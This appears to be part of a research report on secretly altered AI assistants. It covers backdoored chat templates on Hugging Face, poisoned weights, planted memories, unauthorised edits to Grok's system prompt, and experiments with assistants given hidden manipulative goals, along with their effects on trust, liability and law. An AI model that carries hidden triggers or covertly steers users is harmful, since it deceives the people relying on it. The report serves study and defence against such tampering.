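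Obvious mistakes can lower trust even if nobody discovers their cause. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) measured trust by how much people bet on an AI system's answers, and found that five confidently wrong answers were enough to reduce it for a long time. But in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering false statements from language models had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. A backdoor that makes an assistant talk nonsense could therefore reduce trust in it, though users would probably blame ordinary unreliability. Slanted advice contains no obvious mistake that would lower their trust.

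### Learning of the manipulation during the conversation

The DISARM experiment tested how people respond when they learn of manipulation while it is happening. Each participant asked for advice on a topic such as productivity or data privacy. The assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful goal, such as steering users towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. For 250 participants, the conversation looked normal. After the third reply, the other 238 saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the manipulative replies, and participants could open an explanation of each tactic and its possible motive.

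Without the labels, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal on a 100-point scale. With them, beliefs moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The labels also made people judge the assistant much more harshly:

| Rating of the assistant or its advice, from 1 to 7 | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Ethical | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Reliable | 4.8 | 3.2 |
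| Capable | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Participant plans to act on some of the advice | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Participants lowered their opinion of the assistant's ethics and intentions more than their opinion of its ability. Their plans to act on its advice also fell less than their opinion of its motives, so they were still partly willing to rely on an assistant they trusted less. Even with the labels available, about 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives.

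The 78% is probably close to the best such labels could achieve. The labels came from the assistant, which recorded the tactic it was about to use before writing each reply. A real attacker would not provide this record. When the researchers asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

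### Distrust that spreads to other assistants

After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal. Participants who had seen no labels learned of it only then. Their average rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.9 to 3.9, and their intention to act on it fell from 4.2 to 3.6. That intention was still higher than the 3.2 the other group had reported before the explanation, which suggests that people find it easier to reject advice while they are receiving it than after they have absorbed it. The book experiment is consistent with this, since most readers who still had their book kept it after learning that the assistant had been promoting it.

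The researchers then repeated their opening questions about AI assistants in general:

| Belief about AI assistants in general, from 1 to 7 | Without labels: before and after | With labels: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful and competent advice | 5.26, then 5.04 | 5.22, then 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, then 4.54 | 4.61, then 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03, then 4.52 | 4.83, then 4.26 |
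| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29, then 2.99 | 3.47, then 3.07 |

All of these declines were statistically significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54, so distrust did spread beyond the faulty assistant, but more weakly. The largest general decline was about 0.6 points, while ratings of the advice's accuracy fell by a full point among people who had seen no labels.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* concludes that exposure to a manipulative assistant eroded trust in AI generally. The experiment does not quite show this, because participants gave their second set of ratings after the researchers had explained the manipulation. People who talked to the same assistant without being told about the manipulation might have reported no decline. The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest assistant, so part of the change could come from the conversation itself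 or from answering the same questions twice.

### Warnings before the conversation

Most people who worry about manipulation have heard a general warning but have no proof that a particular assistant is deceiving them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Both models had instructions to change participants' minds. Some participants first read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

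The warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. The absolute effect was modest, about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the model would argue added no detectable protection. People who had read a warning trusted generative AI less by an average of 0.8 points out of 100. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 2.4 points. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

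Orchinik and Rand think this suggests that the warning protected people without making them distrust AI in general, which would be good news for anyone who wants to warn users about tampering. But all the models in these experiments were trying to persuade, so the results cannot show whether the warned participants would also have discounted an honest assistant.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to testing this. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' position, instructed to be as persuasive as possible while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger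 version of this message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, but by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the stronger warning. The share of people who abandoned the mistaken view altogether was also lower after that warning, at 22% rather than 34%. The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they had not stopped listening. The model had the same instruction to be truthful in every group, so the warning made people resist arguments that were probably sound.

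A third group read that AI systems may have biases despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as a final authority. This notice had no measurable effect. Orchinik and Rand also gave a general warning, but theirs worked, perhaps because they warned that models can have motives of their own or somebody else's. Hearing that a source may be wrong seems to matter less than hearing that it may be trying to influence you. The studies also differ in other ways, including their topics, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

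The stronger warning also lowered general trust in AI chatbots, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the warned group would report less trust than one from the unwarned group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Even this small effect is not clear evidence that distrust spread. The warning was about "large language models like ChatGPT", and DiGiuseppe and Robison also used ChatGPT as the example when they first asked participants how far they trusted chatbots, so some people may have lowered their rating because of ChatGPT alone.

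On a 100-point scale, the declines in the DISARM experiment would range from 1 to 9.5 points, compared with less than 1 point in the studies by Orchinik and Rand. Confirmed manipulation may therefore damage general trust more than a warning that manipulation is possible. The comparison is rough because the DISARM experiment measured the same people before and after, while Orchinik and Rand compared people who had read a warning with people who had not.

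### One bad assistant and all the others

Other experiments help explain why distrust might spread. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked people to read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind on work. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the story made people think worse of the assistant's whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name. The story still made people think worse of AIs in general if the assistant was an AI, but it did not affect their view of humans in general if the assistant was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are.

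These experiments measured moral judgements, such as how likely AIs are to cause harm, rather than trust. Earlier research by Longoni and others, which Manoli and colleagues summarise, examined mistakes in government welfare programmes. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 people, an AI's failure damaged the reputation of other AIs more than a person's failure damaged that of other people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes another study that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

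In one experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, an AI system gave confidently wrong answers to either mathematics or trivia questions. People then trusted it less on the type it had got wrong than on the other.

How far distrust should spread depends on where the compromise was. A memory planted in one user's account is almost no evidence that anyone else's assistant is compromised, but poisoned weights are a reason to suspect every application that uses the same model, whatever its brand. Users rarely know which model an application runs, so a person who hears of a poisoned model and becomes wary of several assistants may be responding sensibly.

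### How much a rare payload lowers accuracy

Another way to test the word "fundamentally" is to ask how much trust people ought to lose if they knew all the facts. Take the average results for altered chat templates, rounded to 90% of answers correct normally and 15% when the payload is active. Suppose that 1% of systems are compromised, that people use all systems equally, and that the payload activates on 10% of questions. Only the two accuracy figures come from an experiment, and the rest are invented for illustration. Then:

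- average accuracy = 90% − (0.01 × 0.10 × 75 percentage points) = 89.925%

Average accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or about one extra wrong answer in every 1,300 questions. A person who already accepts 130 wrong answers in 1,300 has hardly any reason to change their habits over one more. Attackers would have to compromise two thirds of all systems to lower the average by five percentage points.

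However, the average combines two very different groups. The 99% of users with clean systems lose nothing, while those with a compromised system get 82.5% of their answers right. An attacker also chooses which answers to corrupt and would sensibly focus on important questions, whereas ordinary errors may fall on trivial ones just as often.

Suppose the 10% of questions that activate the payload carry half of everything users have at stake, because they concern large purchases or medical treatment. Weighting each answer by its importance, accuracy on a compromised system is:

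- weighted accuracy = (0.5 × 15%) + (0.5 × 90%) = 52.5%

The system still answers 82.5% of questions correctly, so a user judging it by everyday experience might consider it quite good, even though it gets almost half of the important questions wrong.

Weighting by importance is not enough to support the claim about users in general, since the weighted average over all systems is still 89.6%. The average would fall to about 79% if the attacker picked popular systems and the compromised 1% handled 30% of all questions. A single edit to the system prompt of a widely used assistant could affect that large a share of questions, but an altered file on a model-sharing site probably could not.

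Accuracy scores also count all errors equally. An uncompromised assistant's mistakes about accounting software lead some buyers to package A and others to package B, while a compromised assistant sends them all to the same vendor. In an election or a financial market, thousands of errors in one direction could do damage that the same number of scattered errors would not.

Pillar's claim is defensible if it is about trustworthiness, because a hidden compromise can remove the grounds for trusting an affected system while users continue to trust it. The original announcement offers little support for the claim if it is about what users believe, since Fogel reports no measurement of their trust.

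### When buyers cannot tell honest answers from manipulated ones

Even if few systems are compromised, honest providers may suffer if customers cannot tell which ones. The economist George Akerlof made the classic version of this argument about used cars in 1970. Buyers who cannot recognise a bad car will pay only an average price for any car, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

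For assistants, write h for the share of providers that buyers believe to be honest:

- highest price a buyer will pay = h × value of an honest assistant + (1 − h) × value of a manipulated one

Suppose an honest assistant is worth $20 a month to a buyer and a manipulated one $5. If buyers believe that 5% of providers are manipulated, they will pay up to $19.25 for any of them. If they believe that 40% are, they will pay only $14. An honest provider with costs of $15 per customer could stay in business at the first price but not the second. Its departure would further lower the share of honest providers. Spending more on security would not help, because buyers could not see it.

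The price depends on what buyers believe, so undiscovered tampering does not affect it. A few publicised cases could lower it sharply, even if few systems were actually compromised. The market argument therefore depends more on suspicion than on tampering, and a false accusation could lower the price as much as a true one.

The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison is probably the closest evidence. A warning made people discount arguments from a model instructed to be truthful, as the market argument predicts. But the participants were not paying and could not switch to another assistant, and a loss of persuasive power does not necessarily mean a loss of sales.

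Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, surveyed 48 people in April 2025. Of these, 65% considered advertisements in a language model's answers unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable. More than a third of the written comments raised concerns about trust and objectivity, including the fear of hidden advertisements. The sample is too small to represent the public.

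Buyers of assistants are somewhat less helpless than the argument assumes. Price can be a signal, since cheap resellers failed the audit of newer models more often than expensive resellers did. An honest provider could use signed answers and attestation to prove at least some of its claims. Xu and colleagues propose separating advertisements from the answer by having the model write its answer first and the software then insert finished, labelled advertisements between the sentences. Readers could then discount the advertisements and still trust the rest. However, the labels would not show that the rest was free of manipulation, and a dishonest provider could use them to make a slanted answer look independent.

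### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys of trust in AI reflect everything people have experienced and heard, including useful answers, false ones, political arguments and fears about jobs. In the 2026 DISARM experiment, 68% of participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at 4 or 5 out of 5. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI for advice, and 83% of them already used AI at least once a week, so trust among the general public is probably lower.

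Larger surveys often measure use rather than trust. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 AP-NORC poll in which 60% of 1,437 US adults said they used AI to find information at least some of the time, and a survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI for tasks such as finding products. These figures are not evidence of trust, because people can use an assistant heavily while checking everything it says.

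None of these surveys isolates the effect of tampering on trust. If trust fell next year, the cause might be news of a compromised assistant, but it might equally be a run of ordinary mistakes or a politician's speech. To separate these causes, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a particular case of tampering was discovered, and compare those who had heard of it with those who had not.

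No study appears to have measured how users' trust changes when they learn of a real backdoor. The DISARM experiment comes closest, but its participants had known the assistant for only a few minutes and received a full explanation almost immediately. Someone who learned of a backdoor in an assistant they had used for a year would have a year of decisions to reconsider, with no list of the affected answers. They would also have had a year of good experiences with the assistant, so their trust might fall more or less than it did in the experiment. A survey could have provided the missing evidence if it had already been following Grok's users when xAI announced in 2025 that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation.

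## Who is responsible when outputs are secretly altered

Suppose a business owner buys an accounting package that an AI assistant recommended, finds it unsuitable, and then learns that somebody had secretly altered the assistant. The attacker is the obvious one to blame but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay compensation. The owner would then turn to the companies that built, distributed or ran the assistant, and each could blame another.

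### What each party could have known

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The alteration and its purpose | All of the harm |
| Data supplier, such as a website | Who edited its pages | Unchecked edits by strangers |
| Developer | Training data, internal tests and staff access | Some poisoned data, and changes by a lone insider |
| File hub, such as Hugging Face | The template in every file it hosts | Crude altered templates, and a misleading display |
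| Maker of a program for running models at home | The template it is about to run | Running an unfamiliar template without telling the user |
| Operator | Its system prompt, its logs and where its model came from | Unreviewed prompt changes and unchecked downloads |
| User | The answers, and sometimes the stored memories | Acting on an important answer without checking it |

A common principle in the economics of law holds responsible whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For altered templates, this suggests the hub is responsible. If reading a template takes 15 minutes, one person could read all 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face in about 780 hours, or 20 working weeks. If 100,000 people downloaded a single popular file and each read its template, they would spend 25,000 hours in total, and most of them would not know what to look for.

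The same principle makes different parties responsible for other compromises. A model hub can't find a poisoned preference by reading weights, so the developer is better placed to stop it. Only the operator can control who edits its system prompt. The assistant's maker is responsible for planted memories because it can filter them before storage, as Microsoft says it does.

Commercial steering can involve even more parties. In their paper on generative engine optimization (making content more likely to appear in AI answers), Wen and colleagues describe a retailer that hires a specialist firm, which then spreads favourable posts across other companies' websites. The retailer may not know what the firm published, and the websites' owners may not know that the posts were paid for. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which language models allegedly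 recommended fictitious or low-quality products after someone planted such posts.

### How two platforms answered the template disclosure

Pillar Security reported its altered chat templates to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. According to Fogel, Hugging Face asked for more information five days later and decided on 13 June that the issue was how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. Pillar informed LM Studio on 20 June, and LM Studio replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

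Hugging Face had a reasonable case. Security engineers usually reserve "vulnerability" for a flaw that lets somebody do what a system is supposed to prevent, and nothing in Hugging Face's software had malfunctioned. A hub also can't treat every altered template as suspicious, because people often change templates for innocent reasons, such as working around a software fault. In September 2026, a developer whose template-checking tool is listed on PyPI, a public library of Python software, surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories. Of the 185 that the developer could compare with the original model, 26 produced a different prompt, and those 26 accounted for 26.8% of downloads.

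Splunk searched for malicious templates and found none, which also supports the view that this was not an emergency. An anonymous website called *Canary* claims to have found 24 malicious templates in a scan of 185,000 models. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, but if even a few are genuine, the risk is no longer hypothetical.

Hugging Face's answer is weaker on how its site displayed templates. Its page for a repository showed the template from only one file, so an attacker could put a clean template there and an altered one in the file that most people download. A cautious user might read the displayed template, find nothing wrong and then run a different one. To find the altered version, the user had to open the details of each file separately. A hub may not be able to judge everything its members upload, but it can avoid showing users a different template from the one in the file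 they download.

Nobody expects the maker of a music player to vouch for every song, and a small company like LM Studio can't investigate every volunteer who compresses a model. But LM Studio asked users to review templates that, Fogel reported, its search page did not show and the program loaded automatically. By comparison, Microsoft Office has since 2022 blocked macros (small programs inside documents) by default in files from the internet, so users have to choose deliberately to trust a file.

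Other companies give similar advice. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, an entry in a database of model risks, warns about templates that run malicious code. It tells users to load models only from trusted sources, and to contact the model's creator if a file fails the scan and they cannot isolate it. Contacting the creator helps with an honest mistake but is useless if the creator is the attacker.

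Neither platform appears to have announced a fix since. Fogel and colleagues wrote in the 2026 version of their paper that neither platform had committed to one. In July 2026, the community tool *Chat Template Editor* still carried a warning that Hugging Face's programming interface returns the template from one arbitrary GGUF file, which may differ from the templates in the other files. The warning is undated, so it is only weak evidence that the problem remained.

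A partial fix would not be difficult. Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for templates that search the user's message for particular words and then add instructions. They argue that this would have flagged both altered files in their evaluation, though they acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could disguise the code. Hugging Face could also show each file's own template and mark any difference from the developer's version. Neither measure would require Hugging Face to guarantee that a model is safe. Splunk assigns some responsibility to everyone who converts, hosts or uses GGUF files, advising them to inspect the templates. That is sensible, but Hugging Face can inspect each template once on behalf of everyone.

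### Grok's altered instructions

In the Grok cases, xAI clearly controlled the system, because it develops and runs Grok and writes its system prompt.

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Users could find the instruction because Grok would show its prompt to anyone who asked, which Babuschkin described as deliberate.

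In May, Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed at once, and the problem lasted a few hours. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed a prompt change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person responsible had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how one person had obtained such access.

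The first test of these promises came within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had brought outdated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. the night before. xAI did not call this change unauthorised. The instructions remained active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. The company said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so it took at least three hours to stop them, which is slow for a team set up to respond quickly.

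xAI has kept its promise to publish the prompts only in part. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident did not appear anywhere in the published history. The company was evidently publishing prompts by hand, and he recommended that it do so automatically whenever a prompt changed. By November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text for its Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing of the kind for their leading models. But SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated listing, showed in May 2026 that nobody had changed the collection for six months. Either xAI had left all its prompts untouched for half a year, which seems unlikely, or the published copies were out of date.

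Nobody outside xAI can verify the promise about internal review. The July incident shows that unwanted instructions could still reach users, but they arrived through a software update, so it doesn't prove that an employee acting alone could still edit the prompt.

These alterations came to light because users could read the prompt in February, and the answers in May had nothing to do with the questions. If the employee in May had instead told Grok to favour one accounting package, it would have answered questions about South Africa normally, and the few users who asked about accounting would have seen plausible advice. Publishing the prompt would expose that instruction only if the published version were the one in use. It would not expose a preference in the weights, and The Decoder noted after the July incident that there was still little transparency about Grok's training.

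In all three incidents, xAI investigated itself and chose what to disclose. Its accounts are plausible, but they come from the company with the most to lose.

### What a claimant would have to prove

A person who wants compensation first has to show what the assistant said. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mention a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. The passenger had kept a screenshot, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

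The passenger did not have to explain why the chatbot was wrong. An operator that is liable for false statements to customers may be liable whether an attacker, an insider or an ordinary error caused them. A claimant needs proof of tampering mainly when suing someone else, such as the developer, or when the answer was slanted but contained no false statement.

A screenshot is not enough for those claims. The claimant should preserve the whole conversation, its date, the name of the model, any stored memories and the settings in use. Someone who runs a model at home should keep the original model file, because deleting it would destroy the best evidence. With a hosted assistant, the operator has the most important records: the system prompt at that moment, the exact model version and the text the model received. Operators routinely delete old logs, so a claimant should ask them early to preserve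 the relevant ones.

The hardest part is proving that the alteration caused the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference an intervention makes to the probability of a recommendation, which is effect size under another name. Write q for the altered system's rate of recommending package A and p for the clean system's rate. If the alteration never removes a recommendation that the clean system would have made, then:

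- probability that the alteration caused a particular recommendation = (q − p) ÷ q

In the earlier example, a clean assistant recommends package A in 30 of 100 answers and the altered one in 45. The probability that the alteration caused this owner's recommendation is 15 ÷ 45, or 33%. Civil courts in the United States and England usually require causation to be more likely than not, so the owner would probably lose, even with perfect proof of the alteration. For the probability to exceed 50%, the altered assistant would have to recommend the package more than twice as often as the clean one.

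A blatant alteration is easier to prove. In the template experiment, the average rate of wrong answers rose from about 10% to 85%, so the probability that the template caused a particular wrong answer was about 75 ÷ 85, or 88%. A mild bias spread over many customers is therefore the hardest kind for any one of them to sue over, although a regulator acting for all of them could show that the bias had redirected 15 of every 100.

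The owner would also have to show that they bought the package because of the recommendation, and that another package would have been better. This would be difficult for an owner who had also read reviews and consulted an accountant.

Estimating p and q requires running the system with and without the alteration, which usually only the operator can do. After the July incident, for example, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions, compared the results and identified the lines that had caused the bad behaviour. A claimant without access to those instructions could not repeat the test.

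### The laws that apply

No court or regulator appears to have published a decision under any of the following laws about hidden alteration of a language model's answers, so how these laws would apply is partly a matter of interpretation.

| Law | Date | Who has duties | Free model file from an anonymous uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers; sometimes importers, distributors and online platforms | Outside if there is no commercial activity |
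| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 | Those who supply AI systems or use them professionally | No exemption for free systems, but a model file alone may not count as a system |
| EU AI Act, protection against data poisoning | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Providers of high-risk systems | Outside unless supplied as a high-risk system |
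| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | Normally outside, because editing a template does not make the uploader a developer |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Outside if there is no commercial activity |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Most businesses, and individuals acting in commerce | Inside if the uploader is promoting a product |
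| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Outside |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Outside |

An uploader's anonymity does not remove any legal duty. A vendor that secretly distributes an altered model to sell accounting software is engaged in commerce and could fall under several of these laws, but an investigator would have to identify the vendor first. Criminal laws against computer misuse may also apply to an attacker who breaks into a server, but it is less clear whether they cover someone who only publishes a file that others choose to download.

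### European rules

The new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or property used only for work, so the business owner could not use it to recover the price of unsuitable software.

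A patient would have a better claim if an altered assistant had persuaded them not to go to hospital. Even then, a court would have to decide whether harmful advice makes an assistant defective, because the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still covers products placed on the market before the deadline.

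The directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can succeed by showing that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. An owner with a 33% probability would still struggle, but a patient who had received a plainly altered answer might not.

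An attack by an outsider does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective, for example through inadequate security. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, although the volunteer who wrote it is not. A firm that sells an assistant based on an altered GGUF file therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the anonymous uploader, but someone who downloads the same file at home may have nobody to sue.

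The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban probably does not cover an assistant that slightly favours one accounting package, because the harm would not be significant, but it could cover one that steers people in financial distress towards ruinous loans.

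The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be protected against data poisoning and tampering with trained models. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Those rules also require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which would help claimants. An ordinary shopping assistant is not a high-risk system, so its operator would not have to keep such logs even after the rules apply.

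The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, although developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Only developers of the most powerful models must also protect them against attack and report serious incidents to the European Commission. As a rough test, Commission guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a chat template takes almost no computing power, so the Act places almost no duties on the person who edits it.

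Li, Yi and Chen argue that European regulators rely heavily on accuracy to control misleading output, and that this can even increase misplaced trust. For example, an assistant that makes only true statements about accounting packages but leaves out the best one would do well on an accuracy test.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers product security, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 if attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its software or a severe incident affects the software's security. It must also inform affected users. The August 2026 demonstration against NVIDIA's software would not by itself have required such a report, because the duty had not yet taken effect and researchers, not criminals, had exploited the flaw.

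This law makes the 2025 argument over the word "vulnerability" matter more in practice. According to its preamble, hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market, so Hugging Face is probably not responsible under the law for every uploaded file. LM Studio, however, distributes its own program. If it supplies that program commercially in the EU and attackers start exploiting the automatic loading of templates, the company would have to decide whether this is a weakness in its product. Telling users to choose trusted models would hardly settle the question.

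### American rules

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Advertisers must also disclose payments that would affect how people judge an endorsement. The Commission has applied these rules to protect small businesses as well as households.

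The nearest precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a comparison website that had called its rankings of loans and other financial products objective while selling the top places. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. An operator that secretly took money to favour one accounting package would be in much the same position, and public promises to the contrary would strengthen the case against it. Qiu and Mei record that, as of May 2026, OpenAI stated that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic stated that Claude would remain free of advertising.

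If an outsider altered the assistant, the operator might have believed its own promises. Qiu and Mei recommend disclosure rules for payment by advertisers, competition law for a platform's preference for its own products, and better security against steering by outsiders. The Commission has also used its power over unfair practices against companies with poor data security. It can use that power only when the harm is substantial and customers could not reasonably avoid it. An alteration that customers can't see fits the second condition well.

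The 31 companies that Microsoft found trying to plant memories would be easier to pursue than an anonymous uploader, because all were real businesses. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced action against any of them. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, so the business owner would have to rely on contract law or a state consumer law.

State laws on AI incidents concern catastrophic risks, not slanted advice. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a usual deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

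None of xAI's prompt changes would have required a report in California, because they did not change the model's weights or injure anyone. In Europe, an unauthorised edit to a commercial app's prompt might now count as a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the authorities accept that it affected the integrity of an important function. Otherwise, an operator that discovers a hidden commercial bias in its own assistant may have no duty to report it under these incident laws, and its customers may never learn that they have grounds for a claim.
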